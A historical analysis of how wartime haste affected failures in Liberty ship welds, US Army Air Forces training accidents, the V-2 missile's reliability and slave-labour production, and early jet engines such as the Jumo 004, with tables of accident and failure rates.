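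Kobayashi credits the French engineer Georges Charpy with explaining the change from ductile to brittle behaviour early in the twentieth century. Charpy also developed a test for it, in which a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar and the tester measures how much energy the bar absorbs. Tipper showed that this known property of steel was breaking ships. Her work also explained why British welded ships had less trouble. British steel contained more manganese in proportion to its carbon, which made it tougher in the cold, and some batches of American steel were so poor that they could crack in tropical waters.

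The Board reached the same conclusion in its final report in July 1946. It blamed notches (anything from a sharp corner to a flaw in a weld) in steel that was sensitive to them at the temperatures the ships sailed in. Steel specifications were not strict enough to exclude such steel. The Board also decided that locked-in stresses had contributed little, although the Truman Committee had discussed them at length two years earlier. Kobayashi still thinks locked-in stresses were the main cause in the Schenectady's case.

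### Counting the broken ships

The Board's final figures cover welded merchant ships of every type, not only Liberty ships.

| Welded merchant ships, to early 1946 | Number | Share of all ships |
|---|---|---|
| Built | 4,694 | 100% |
| Had at least one fracture | 970 | 20.7% |
| Had a complete fracture of the main deck or the bottom | 25 | 0.5% |
| Lost | 8 | 0.2% |

Four of the eight ships lost broke in two, and crews abandoned the other four after they fractured, according to *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) quotes the Board's total of 26 deaths. The Truman Committee attributed 11 deaths to the Liberty ship John P. Gaines, which broke in two off the Aleutian Islands in 1943.

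Popular accounts often greatly exaggerate the failures. *Fracture*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, states that about 30% of the early Liberty ships suffered "catastrophic fracture". The official figures near 30 per 100 ships count incidents of every kind, however small. The Truman Committee reported 28.2 incidents for every 100 Liberty ships in a sample of 1,655, and 31.9 for every 100 welded ships of all types delivered before July 1943. Some ships cracked more than once, so only 20.9% of the Liberty ships in the sample had cracked. Of the 467 incidents in that sample, 93 belonged to the most serious class, in which the ship was lost or unsafe.

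The claim that more than 200 Liberty ships sank seems to come from a similar slip. Kobayashi writes in his summary that more than 200 Liberty ships were sunk or damaged beyond repair, but in his main text he cites an earlier count of 233 ships sunk or seriously damaged. Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* gives almost the same figures for welded ships of all types up to 1953: about 1,250 with brittle fractures, 230 of them serious, and 12 ships broken in two. Most of these ships stayed afloat despite their cracks. The Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021) claims that 19 Liberty ships split in two without warning, which is also hard to reconcile with a total of 12 for all types.

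### Did faster building mean more cracks?

Economists have long used the Liberty ship as an example of learning by doing, since the more ships a yard had built, the fewer hours of labour each new one took. The example assumes that later ships were as good as earlier ones. Thompson doubted this and examined National Archives records from one large yard, the California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, in Los Angeles. The records gave each ship's labour hours, construction dates and any fractures. Calship's first ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour. A ship it delivered in June 1943 took 31 days and 406,000 hours.

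Thompson measured quality by a ship's chance of developing a serious fracture. Output per worker predicted that chance very well, with ships more likely to crack as their yard became more productive. He blamed poor supervision and careless welding by workers whose pay rewarded speed. After he allowed for new cranes and machinery, fuller use of the yard and the loss of quality, learning explained almost none of the gain in productivity. He put the share of Liberty ships that fractured at more than 10%. That figure probably includes damage that the Board considered less serious, because by March 1946 the Board had only 132 cases in its most serious class, among ships of all types. Thompson published a revised version of the study in 2001.

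The detailed evidence comes from a single yard. Building speed no longer predicts cracking when Thompson's figures for the four largest yards are compared with the Truman Committee's count of cracked ships.

| Yard | Fewest labour hours for one ship | Shortest building time | Ships that had cracked by spring 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 406,000 | 31 days | 43% |
| Oregon, Portland | 294,000 | 20 days | 33% |
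| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 412,000 | 28 days | 10% |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 302,000 | 25 days (and one publicity stunt in about a week) | 8% |

Oregon and Richmond No. 2 were both Kaiser yards and about equally efficient, but Oregon's ships cracked four times as often. Other differences make the yards harder to compare. Bethlehem-Fairfield riveted part of each hull, and a larger share of some yards' ships sailed in cold waters. Thompson could still be right that workers in a particular yard welded worse when they hurried, but pace alone did not determine how many ships cracked.

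Changes over time also suggest this. The average building time kept falling after June 1943, to about 42 days, but the ships delivered after that month had 9.4 incidents per 100 by May 1944, compared with 31.9 for earlier ships. Part of the improvement came from the newer ships having spent less time at sea, most of them through only one winter. But the yards had also rounded the hatch corners, trained their welders and begun to follow the planned sequences, and none of this required them to slow down.

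### How much was haste

A brittle fracture needs both a notch and steel that cannot tolerate it at that temperature. Rushed work added notches, and unsuitable steel was accepted because its weakness was not understood. Removing either cause would have prevented most of the fractures, so assigning each a percentage of the blame makes little sense.

Haste contributed heavily to the notches. The Commission took a design meant for rivets and welded it with few other changes. The number of American shipyards able to build large ocean-going ships rose from 10 in 1936 to 81 in June 1943, so the new yards had to hire welders with no knowledge of ships and shipfitters who knew little about welding. The Truman Committee found that government inspectors were often not strict enough and that their superiors sometimes failed to support them. According to TWI, half the fractures in T2 tankers began at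 welds with no awkward design feature nearby, which suggests poor workmanship.

The steel's part in the failure does not count as rushed deployment, because the buyers did not know to ask for tougher plate. Such plate was possible, since Kiel University shows that steel from a ship of about 1920 did better in Charpy tests than steel from Liberty ships. But Williams and Meyerson found that the Capitan's steel met the standards of its day, and the committee that published their work stated that nobody then considered notch sensitivity important to steel quality. The Charpy test was available, but it was not normally used on ship plate, so the yards did not skip it to save time.

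Haste affected the choice of steel less directly. The Truman Committee wrote that there had not been time for extensive research into which steel best suited welded ships, so the yards used what the mills already knew how to make. More time might have helped, but only if someone had thought to test steel in the cold. Sending a few welded ships to sea for a winter or two would have been surer, because the cracks would have appeared whether or not anyone understood them. Instead, American yards had delivered about 1,700 welded ships by the end of June 1943, six weeks before the order to round the hatch corners.

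## Aircraft lost outside combat during the expansion of 1941 to 1945

Calship's records connected cracks with the pace of building at only one shipyard. The US Army Air Forces, the forerunner of today's Air Force, recorded accidents and flying hours across a whole service. It grew from 2,402 aircraft in July 1939 to 79,908 in July 1944, according to its *Aircraft and Equipment*. Thousands of airmen died in accidents during this expansion, partly because they flew far more and partly because, for a time, each hour of flying was more dangerous. The records can be used to separate the two effects.

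### What the Army counted

The Army Air Forces' Statistical Digest (1945), reissued in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011), lists 52,651 aircraft accidents inside the United States between December 1941 and August 1945. They wrecked 13,873 aircraft and killed 14,903 people. An "accident" meant a death, a major injury or damage that took at least ten hours of labour to repair. Only about one accident in nine was fatal.

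A later count, *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945* (Mireles, 2024), supports these totals. It lists 6,350 fatal accidents and more than 15,530 deaths. The Digest lists 6,039 fatal accidents but covers a period 15 months shorter. Mireles worked from the microfilmed report of each accident, according to the American Aviation Historical Society's review of the book.

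Losses overseas are harder to sort by cause. The CAF Utah Wing's *Amazing WWII Aircraft Facts* uses the Digest's figures of 43,581 aircraft lost overseas, 22,948 of them on combat missions and 20,633 from other causes. The second figure is the total minus losses on combat missions, so it probably includes aircraft that the enemy bombed on the ground and worn-out aircraft that units scrapped, as well as accidents. Some losses on combat missions were also accidents, such as a bomber that hit a hill in fog on its way home. The Digest's tables of overseas losses by aircraft type don't separate combat losses from accidents.

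StrategyPage's *Confusing World War II Aircrew Losses* (2025) gives 88,119 Army Air Forces deaths worldwide, about 59% of them in combat and 29% (25,844) in accidents. It places half of the accident deaths in the United States, about 2,000 fewer than the Digest lists there, so these shares are approximate.

### More flying, or more dangerous flying?

The hours in this table are the number of accidents divided by the accident rate. The figures up to 1940 include the few American aircraft overseas, and later figures cover only the United States.

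| Year to June | Hours flown (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Deaths per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 0.3 | 468 | 144 | 11 | 16 |
| 1935 | 0.4 | 453 | 101 | 7 | 11 |
| 1940 | 0.9 | 478 | 51 | 5 | 10 |
| 1941 | 2.2 | 1,304 | 58 | 5 | 9 |
| 1942 | 7.6 | 5,612 | 74 | 8 | 14 |
| 1943 | 22.4 | 15,652 | 70 | 8 | 19 |
| 1944 | 38.7 | 20,883 | 54 | 6 | 14 |
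| 1945 | 25.7 | 10,798 | 42 | 5 | 15 |

Between 1940 and 1943, the number of accidents rose 32.7-fold, as flying hours rose 23.9-fold and the accident rate rose 1.37-fold. If the accident rate had stayed at its 1940 level of 51, the flying done in 1943 would have produced about 11,400 accidents, so the higher rate added about 4,250. The death rate rose more than the accident rate. At the 1940 death rate, about 2,150 people would have died in 1943, but 4,209 did.

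The accident rate rose at the start of the expansion, peaked in 1942 and then fell while the force was still growing. In 1944 the service had 44 times as many accidents as in 1940, but it also flew 41 times as many hours.

Time's *Glad to be Wrong* reported that veteran airmen had expected accident rates to go "skyhigh", but the rate for the first eight months of 1942 was below the average for 1930 to 1940. It said the fatality rate had risen only "by a whisker", or 0.014 per 1,000 hours. That figure matches the rise in fatal accidents in the Digest, but deaths per hour had risen by about half.

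The average fatal accident killed about 2.0 people in 1940 and 2.7 in 1945, because more people were on board. Training aircraft had half of the accidents from 1942 onwards but less than a quarter of the deaths. The B-17 and B-24 heavy bombers had 6% of the accidents and 31% of the deaths. The National Park Service's *World War II Plane Crashes in National Parks* describes one bomber accident. On 1 August 1944, six B-24s took off from Muroc in California to practise gunnery and formation flying, and one cut the tail off another over Death Valley. Sixteen men died, and one gunnery student parachuted to safety.

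### Where the extra accidents came from

When the Air Corps began planning its expansion in the autumn of 1938, training officers worried that the quality of training would suffer, according to *The Foundations of a War Training Program*, a chapter of the official history. Until then the Air Corps had relied on strict entry requirements and small classes. Hussey (2004), in *Air Force Flight Screening*, recounts that it later needed 100,000 aircrew and relaxed the requirements, but tightened them again as the need for pilots changed.

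Expansion also reduced the proportion of experienced instructors and commanders. The War Department warned early on that it had fallen sharply, and told the public to expect more accidents. The department blamed personnel errors for 77% of the fatal accidents of 1940 and faulty material for 4%, though "personnel error" can include mistakes caused by a badly designed cockpit. Training deaths among student pilots rose from 13 per 1,000 before the war to 20 per 1,000, according to Time's *Death in Training*.

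Flying-school graduates often still had to learn to fly the aircraft they would fight in. Kelley's *They Too Served* quotes a March 1943 message from General Carl Spaatz, a senior commander in the war against Germany, who wanted no graduates without "specialized transition training", meaning practice on the type they would fly in combat. Fighters were especially hard for beginners, who flew them alone. In 1942 the P-40 fighter had 507 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the United States, about ten times the rate for primary trainers, although it was already a familiar aircraft.

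Weather killed many crews too. The writer Mason Webb describes a Navy transport that hit a tree in fog at Indianapolis on Christmas Day 1944, killing all five men on board. But weather cannot explain much of the change in the rate, which had no regular winter peak. July 1942 was as bad as January, and the worst month of 1943 was May.

### The B-26

The Army ordered the B-26, a fast twin-engined bomber, in September 1939 from drawings, without a prototype. Its small wing gave it a high landing speed, and if an engine failed on take-off the pilot had very little time to react. Crews called it the Widowmaker. After a run of crashes in 1942 the Army considered ending production, but decided instead to enlarge the wing and improve training. Factories delivered 263 B-26s in 1941 and 2,364 in 1943.

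The B-25 is a useful comparison because it was also a twin-engined bomber that the Army ordered in the same month without a prototype.

| Bomber | Accidents per 100,000 hours in the US, 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Jan–Aug 1945 | Deaths per 100,000 hours, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | 55 | 39 | 25 | 23 | 33 |
| B-24 | 75 | 39 | 33 | 29 | 57 |
| B-25 | 104 | 44 | 24 | 24 | 34 |
| B-26 | 162 | 65 | 37 | 31 | 74 |
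| B-29 | – | 72 | 59 | 34 | 68 |

The B-26 had a higher accident rate than the B-25 every year. If it had matched the B-25's rate each year, it would have had about 500 accidents instead of 739. The Army had rushed both aircraft, so the extra accidents were probably due more to the B-26's small wing than to the lack of a prototype. However, a prototype might have shown how hard the B-26 was to land, and the Army could then have changed the wing before hundreds of new pilots flew the aircraft.

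Between 1942 and 1945, the accident rate fell by 81% for the B-26, which received a new wing and extra crew training, and by 77% for the B-25, which received neither. Most of the B-26's improvement must have come from something the two aircraft shared, such as more experienced instructors and mechanics.

### The B-29

The B-29 was a much more ambitious aircraft, with pressurised cabins and remote-controlled guns. Each one cost $605,360 in 1944, about three times as much as a B-17. The Army ordered hundreds before the first one flew in September 1942. Its new Wright engines overheated and had magnesium parts, which burn fiercely. On 18 February 1943 an engine fire spread to the wing of the second prototype near Seattle. The aircraft crashed into a meat-packing plant, killing the test pilot Eddie Allen, the ten others on board and about 20 people on the ground.

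The B-29 programme went ahead, and after accepting no aircraft in the first half of 1943, the Army accepted seven in July and 92 by the end of the year. The factories kept building to a fixed design while engineers were still making changes, so new aircraft went straight to modification centres. In March 1944, when the first groups were due to leave for India, hardly any of their aircraft were ready. Mechanics and factory workers spent about five weeks, often outdoors in the Kansas winter, replacing engine parts and fitting missing equipment on about 150 aircraft, an effort later called the Battle of Kansas. By the end of April, 94 B-29s had reached the theatres of war against Japan.

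The crews were not ready either. According to the aviation historian Barrett Tillman (2011), the 58th Bomb Wing, the first B-29 unit, wanted pilots with 400 hours on multi-engined aircraft but could not find enough, and only a tenth of its men had served overseas. Tillman judges that the Army needed the bomber too urgently to ground it "for mere safety reasons".

Even so, the B-29's accident rate at home was not extraordinary. In 1943 it was 72 per 100,000 hours, based on only five accidents in about 7,000 hours. That was close to the B-24's rate in 1942, and the B-29's rate fell by more than half in two years. The B-29 had twice as many deaths per hour as the B-17, but only slightly more than the B-24. These figures leave out flights from India and the Pacific islands, where crews took off with heavy loads in the heat and engine trouble was most dangerous.

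The United States lost more B-29 bombers in combat than in accidents at home during the Second World War. Accidents at home wrecked 119 between 1943 and August 1945, while 103 were lost in raids on Japanese aircraft factories alone and dozens more in raids on cities. SpeedReaders' *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941–1945* reports that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the B-29s that bombed Japan, said he had lost more of them in training accidents than in combat. It takes him to have meant only the summer of 1945, and he may have been right about that period.

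B-29s based in the Mariana Islands began bombing Japan in November 1944. If the Army had spent another year testing the aircraft, that campaign would have started three months after Japan actually surrendered.

### Comparisons with other air forces

About 55,500 airmen died in RAF Bomber Command, which bombed Germany mostly by night, and about 8,200 of them, or 15%, died in accidents. That is half the American share, but it does not show that the British flew more safely. The American figure covers a whole service, including its flying schools. Bomber Command ran the later stages of its crews' training, but most of its men had learned to fly elsewhere, many of them in Canada, and its total excludes deaths at those schools. It also lost a far larger proportion of its men to the enemy, which lowers the accident share even if accidents are just as frequent.

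The Luftwaffe graded damage as a percentage and normally wrote off an aircraft at 60% or more. The Americans recorded an accident whenever an aircraft needed ten hours of repairs, so a list of German write-offs is more comparable to the 13,873 American wrecks than to the 52,651 accidents. Differing definitions also affect comparisons over time. Tillman compares the wartime bombers' 30 to 40 accidents per 100,000 hours with the Air Force's rate of fewer than two "major mishaps" between 1980 and 2000. The wartime rate for wrecked aircraft of all types, 15 per 100,000 hours, is a fairer comparison and is still more than seven times the later rate.

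### Which peacetime?

Between December 1941 and August 1945 the service had 6,039 fatal accidents in about 96 million hours of flying in the United States. How many of these to blame on the expansion depends on the peacetime rate used for comparison. Those hours would have produced about 4,700 fatal accidents at the rate of the year to June 1940, and about 6,600 at the average rate of the 1930s.

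The 1930s average is too high a baseline because it includes years with older aircraft and much higher accident rates. The 1940 rate may also be too high, because the rate had been falling by about a tenth each year since 1930. If that had continued, it would have been about 37 per 100,000 hours in 1943 instead of 70. But a peacetime baseline may be too low in another respect, because wartime crews practised gunnery and tight formation flying much more than a peacetime service would have.

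Flying was already deadly long before this expansion. In the First World War, the Army's air service was the only American arm in which more men died violently outside combat than in combat, according to *Quite Young Limbs That Bled*, a history of its accidents.

Some of the extra deaths of 1942 and 1943 came from shortcuts, such as lowering entry requirements and sending pilots to combat units without practice on their aircraft. Others came from having so many beginners. A service that grew 33-fold in five years could not have matched the experience of the old Air Corps, even with careful training. The accident totals do not separate accidents caused by poor training from those caused by inexperience.

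## The V-2 missile and the arithmetic of many parts, 1942 to 1945

The V-2, the German ballistic missile that first hit London in September 1944, had one engine and no crew. Thousands of parts had to work during a flight of about five minutes, and nobody could repair one that failed. When an engine failed on a B-29, by contrast, the crew could sometimes shut it down and land on the other three. Hitler ordered mass production of the V-2 after seven test launches. By the time engineers were testing a fix for missiles breaking up in flight, the factories had built about 1,900 of them.

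### How it flew

The V-2 stood 14 metres tall and weighed 12.5 tonnes at launch, about 70% of it alcohol and liquid oxygen. Steam from hydrogen peroxide drove a turbine, which pumped more than 120 kilograms of propellant into the engine every second. Gyroscopes sensed when the missile strayed from its course, and rudders on the fins and graphite vanes in the exhaust steered it back. After about a minute, once the missile was fast enough to reach its target, the guidance system shut off the engine. The missile coasted to a height of about 80 km and fell faster than sound, carrying a one-tonne warhead to targets up to 320 km away.

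General Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the programme, wanted half the missiles to land within about 800 metres of the target at full range. According to Kloeppel's US Air Force staff college paper, *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II* (1997), the V-2 in service could reliably hit only an area about 15 km across.

### Ordered before it worked

The first missile, launched on 13 June 1942 from the army's research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, fell into the sea 1.3 km away. The second missile's nose broke off. The third flew about 190 km on 3 October, just five years after the engineers had drawn up their plans (Petersen, 2005, *Engineering Consent*). Only one of the four missiles launched later that autumn went further than 15 km. On 22 December 1942 Hitler signed the order for mass production.

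Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected the final technical data by July 1943. The planners had been aiming for 300 missiles a month by January 1944. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, Gerhard Degenkolb, the head of a new production committee, demanded 300 a month by October 1943 and 900 by December. His committee also approved some untried design changes without Dornberger's knowledge. The factories did not reach 600 a month until the autumn of 1944.

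Some of the pressure came from the developers. According to Kloeppel, Dornberger lobbied Speer and Hitler for priority, talking up successes and playing down delays. On 7 July 1943 he and Wernher von Braun, the technical director, showed Hitler a film of the October 1942 flight, and Hitler put the missile at the top of the armaments programme. By then engineers at Peenemünde had tried to launch 30 missiles, and ten had come down within 10 km of the pad. Two days after the meeting, two more failed at take-off, and one fell on a pump building. In September von Braun told an official commission that development was practically complete, but in mid-1944 the engineers still had no full parts list.

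Before the Germans began firing the V-2, R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, wrote that German technicians would probably prefer to wait until their designs were more complete. He predicted that if Hitler overruled them, the rocket would soon enter use "in its premature form". Weapons and Warfare reproduces the passage.

### Break-ups over Poland

British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, and in November the German army began launching from Blizna, in occupied Poland. At Peenemünde most missiles had fallen into the sea, where nobody could examine the wreckage. At Blizna they fell on land, and from February 1944 many were built in the mass-production factory. These firings were closer to operational testing, and they exposed a latent defect. By mid-March, 26 missiles had launched successfully, but only four had reached the target area in good order. The missiles were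 breaking up as they fell back into thicker air.

The engineers first suspected too much pressure in the alcohol tank. After five months of firing they still had not found the cause, and a general in the army's weapons office recommended putting observers where the missiles landed. Around the end of May, Dornberger and von Braun set up camp in the middle of the target zone. The engineers also began measuring the temperature at the missile's tip. Their eventual remedy was a tube they nicknamed "tin trousers", which stiffened the forward part of the missile's skin. On 30 August 1944 the army ordered a battery to test 80 missiles with the tube.

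This table gives the number of recorded test launches, some at Blizna in the spring but most at a new range in the Tuchola Forest in the autumn.

| Outcome | 20 April to 30 June 1944 | September to December 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted launches | 171 | 192 |
| Failed at launch, or lost power or guidance | 45 (26%) | 25 (13%) |
| Broke up in the air | 93 (54%) | 51 (27%) |
| Reached the ground whole | 32 (19%) | 57 (30%) |
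| Outcome not recorded | 1 (1%) | 59 (31%) |

Some missiles in the fourth row fell far short of the target. In the spring, 74% of the missiles that survived the launch phase broke up. The autumn share was between 31% and 66%, depending on what happened to the 59 missiles without a recorded outcome. Even 66% would be an improvement, but the tube did not eliminate the fault, and some V-2s that Soviet engineers fired in 1947 still broke up on the way down.

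Germany launched nearly 3,200 V-2s in combat. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen*, 1,115 hit England and 1,524 fell on continental Europe, so about five in six arrived somewhere in enemy territory. More than half of those aimed at London, however, fell short of the city's civil defence region. British intelligence had tried to make them fall short by sending false reports that the missiles were flying too far, though Kloeppel finds little evidence that the reports changed the German aim.

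### Multiplying thousands of chances

The earlier torpedo example multiplied three probabilities. The same rule works for a missile with thousands of parts, provided that the failure of any one part ruins the flight and that the parts fail independently. If the first part works with probability r1, the second with r2 and so on, the reliability of the whole is

R = r1 × r2 × … × rn

With 100 parts that each work 99% of the time, R is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With 1,000 such parts, R falls to about 1 in 23,000. To get back to 0.37, each of the 1,000 parts must work 99.9% of the time. When failures are rare, R is close to e^(−nq), where n is the number of parts, q is the chance that a part fails, and nq is the average number of failures per flight. In both 0.37 cases, that average is one. A designer who uses ten times as many parts therefore needs each to fail a tenth as often to keep R the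 same.

Suppose the V-2 had 1,000 essential parts. The spring launch-phase failure rate of 26% would then mean that the average part failed about once in 3,300 flights. By the autumn, it would have failed about once in 7,200. To be 95% confident that a single part failed less than once in 3,300 trials, engineers would need to test it nearly 10,000 times without a failure.

Launching a whole missile tests all the parts together, but engineers learn little unless they can tell which one failed. On 27 January 1944, the first missile from the new underground factory to go on the Peenemünde test stand blew up three seconds after ignition. The engineer in charge complained that they had blown up a million marks to guess at something they could have learned from an instrument that cost as much as a small motorcycle. He exaggerated the price. Kloeppel gives an average of 121,000 marks per missile.

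### Lusser's law and its legend

Reliability engineers call the product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's other long-range weapon, the V-1 flying bomb. MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability* repeats the popular story that von Braun's group watched the first ten V-1s explode on the launch pad or drop into the English Channel, then called in Lusser, a mathematician, who quickly derived the rule.

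Several details of the story are wrong. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft, and the Luftwaffe developed it in competition with von Braun's army project. Lusser was an aeronautical engineer, and normandy1944.info's *Robert Lusser* lists the V-1 among his designs. The story's mention of the English Channel suggests combat launches, but Kloeppel describes a first attack, on 13 June 1944, in which one of four flying bombs landed within 5 km of its aim point and none of the others came closer than 35 km. Many real failures could have inspired the story. In May 1943, both V-1s launched in front of Speer and other officials crashed into the sea, but the commission still recommended mass production.

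According to the website Technocrazed, the engineers first assumed that a missile was as reliable as its weakest part, then that it was as reliable as its average part, until a mathematician, Erich Pieruschka, helped Lusser correct these assumptions. Both give a reliability of 0.99 for the missile with 100 parts. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* gives a less doubtful account, in which Lusser worked on V-1 tests at Peenemünde, became one of the first people to see reliability as a separate engineering discipline, and later joined the US Army's Redstone Arsenal. He cannot have discovered the mathematics, because the rule for multiplying independent probabilities is about two centuries older than the V-1.

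The rule fails when faults are connected. Suppose 100 parts come from one batch of metal, which has a 1% chance of being bad, and bad metal ruins all of them. Each part then has a reliability of 0.99, and so does the missile. The V-2's break-ups were also connected, because every missile went through much the same heat and strain on the way down. Making each part more carefully to the same drawings would not have fixed a weak structure.

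Spare parts also affect reliability. If either of two parts is enough, and each works with probability 0.9, the pair fails only when both do, so it works with probability 0.99. Udwadia, in *A Note on the Reliability of Redundant Systems*, shows that duplicating components is generally better than duplicating whole subsystems. For a subsystem that needs two such parts, two complete copies give a reliability of 0.96, while duplicating each part separately gives 0.98. Spares add weight, however, and the V-2 had only one engine and one set of pumps.

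### Mittelwerk

More people died in the V-2's factory than in the cities it was fired at. On 25 August 1943, a week after the raid on Peenemünde, von Braun chaired a staff meeting that recommended producing the missile underground with concentration camp labour, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Three days later the SS brought 107 prisoners from Buchenwald to a new camp, Dora, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*. Prisoners from the camp dug out the Mittelwerk factory in tunnels under a mountain in central Germany, and then worked in it.

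The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* reports that in the first six months, more than 6,000 prisoners died at Dora or were sent by the SS to die in other camps. Conditions improved somewhat once production began in early 1944, partly because the SS wanted to keep semi-skilled assembly workers alive. Deaths at Dora fell to 995 over seven months, but conditions worsened again in November.

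About 60,000 prisoners worked on V-weapons and 20,000 of them died, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Slave Labor Built V-Weapons*. Petersen gives 20,000 as an upper estimate, which includes 1,500 people who died in British air raids in April 1945 and prisoners whom the SS sent to the gas chambers or murdered while evacuating the camp. Kloeppel puts the number of people killed by V-1 and V-2 attacks together at almost 9,000.

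Haste contributed to these deaths. Germany did not have enough skilled workers to build the weapons as quickly as it wanted, and the worst period was the rush to dig the tunnels. American shipyards were also rushed and short of skilled labour, but they hired and trained people. The SS also killed prisoners on a vast scale in places that had nothing to do with missile production. The schedule helps to explain when and where these prisoners died, but the willingness to work them to death came from the regime.

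The engineers adapted the missile's design so that prisoners could assemble it. They were responsible for the pace and quality of assembly, and they reported "saboteurs" to the SS, which hanged prisoners in public. Prisoners had every reason to sabotage the missiles, but a starving man's bad weld looks much like a deliberate one. The design was also still changing. Nobody can tell from the launch records how many failures came from sabotage, from exhaustion or from faults in the drawings. The US Navy had blamed its submarine captains for the Mark 14's faults, but at Mittelwerk the people blamed could be killed.

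### What more testing would have changed

After the war, American crews launched captured V-2s without wartime pressure. Of 47 launches between 1946 and 1948, ten (21%) failed to climb above 20 km, a rate between the German launch-phase failure rates for the spring and autumn of 1944. The comparison is rough, because the Americans were using ageing parts and some of their missiles carried an experimental second stage. Still, it suggests that many of the German launch failures came from the difficulty of the missile itself and would have happened even without the wartime rush.

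Better reliability would have made little military difference. If every V-2 launched in combat had arrived, about a fifth more would have come down in enemy territory. Accuracy mattered far more, since an area 15 km across is nearly 90 times as large as the 1.6 km circle that Dornberger had wanted. Kloeppel quotes Churchill's estimate that 120 V-weapons a day, with none shot down, would have dropped only two or three one-ton bombs per square mile each week. Radio guide beams improved the aim of some batteries, but not enough to hit a particular factory or bridge. In March 1945 Germany fired 11 V-2s at the Rhine bridge at Remagen, which American troops had captured, and all missed.

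The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that V-weapon production in 1944 and 1945 cost as much as building 24,000 fighters, and Weapons and Warfare concludes that German missile development shortened the war. That conclusion may be too strong, because by late 1944 Germany lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use many more fighters. The V-1 carried a warhead of similar size for about 5,000 marks, a twenty-fourth of the V-2's price, though Allied defences could shoot it down.

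The V-2 attacks lasted less than seven months, so another half-year of testing would have left Germany only a few weeks to use the missile before the Allies overran the launch sites. Kloeppel concludes that Germany deployed both V-weapons too early, because such missiles became valuable only with advanced guidance and atomic warheads. Germany was years away from having either, and more test launches at Blizna would not have produced them.

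## Early jet and rocket aircraft, 1941 to the mid-1950s

The jet and rocket aircraft that the Luftwaffe introduced in 1944 had engines almost as new as the V-2's, but unlike the missile they carried pilots. Britain and the United States brought in jets at about the same time, and expanded their jet forces quickly after the Korean War began in 1950. In all three countries, pilots died because of engine faults, unfamiliar handling and training meant for slower aircraft. Haste caused some of these deaths, but some pilots would have died learning to fly jets even without it.

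### Why the Jumo 004 wore out

In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas turns a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor, and then leaves the back of the engine faster than the air came in, which pushes the aircraft forward. The turbine blades spin thousands of times a minute in gas hot enough to weaken steel. The spinning pulls on the metal, which slowly stretches, an effect called creep, and eventually cracks.

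The Junkers Jumo 004 powered the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. The first version of the engine used plenty of nickel, cobalt and molybdenum, and in 1943 it could run for 50 hours between overhauls. Germany did not have enough of these metals for thousands of engines, so Junkers made the production version's combustion chambers from ordinary steel coated with aluminium. It made the turbine blades first from an alloy with 30% nickel and later from one with almost none, and eventually made them hollow so that air from the compressor could cool them.

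These blades lasted about 25 hours. Mechanics then examined the turbine and could approve it for another ten hours, but some engines wore out after only ten. Britain's Welland jet engine ran for 150 hours between overhauls, according to Russell's review of the book *Making Jet Engines in World War II* in the RAF's journal.

Pilots could also ruin the engine by opening the throttle too quickly. The fuel flow rose at once, but the compressor took time to speed up. With too little air for the fuel, the temperature jumped and overheated the blades, and sometimes the engine caught fire. A pilot on a bad approach therefore could not quickly add power and go around again, as he could in a propeller fighter. Closing the throttle abruptly was also risky, because it could put out the flame in the combustion chambers and stop the engine.

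Allied pilots learned to attack Me 262s as they took off or landed. This makes it hard to sort the losses by cause, because an aircraft shot down on its approach counts as a combat loss even if its engines responded too slowly for it to escape.

### Cheap on purpose, or merely new?

In *What is technical success?* (2018), a defence of her book on wartime jet engines, the historian Hermione Giffard argues that the German Air Ministry adopted the jet as a simple, cheap substitute for piston engines that had become too costly to make and improve. She writes that officials "knowingly" sacrificed reliability, performance and even safety to get jets flying quickly and in large numbers. She rejects older accounts that treat the Jumo 004 as a brilliant engine that Germany used before it was mature. Her essay *Might and Right* (2024), on the history site Shells and Pebbles, adds that the idea of German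 "wonder weapons" owes more to the Cold War than to Nazi propaganda, where she has not found the phrase.

Her book's figures, as Russell reports them, support the claim that the engine was cheap. A Jumo 004 took 700 hours of labour to build, compared with 3,000 for a piston engine, although BMW had cut the time for some of its piston engines to 1,250 hours by the end of the war. Poor quality kept about a third of the jet engines from entering service. Unskilled workers could make much of the engine, and concentration camp prisoners built it in the same mountain as the V-2.

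In *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (2018), the German historian Lutz Budrass agrees that Junkers deliberately designed the Jumo 004 jet engine to use cheap materials, but denies that it was shoddy. Work on the low-nickel version began soon after the engine first ran in October 1940, when Germany was winning the war. He argues that the engine's short life was manageable because units replaced it after 25 hours and had plenty of spares. Piston engines had to run for 100 hours between overhauls, but in 1942 the average Bf 109 fighter on the Eastern Front lasted only 65 hours and the average Fw 190 in the west only 25.

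A Jumo 004 required 28 hours of labour for each hour it ran before its first overhaul, while a piston engine that lasted 100 hours required 30, and one of the cheaper BMW engines only about 12. The Jumo saved labour mainly because few German fighters survived long enough to wear out a longer-lasting engine.

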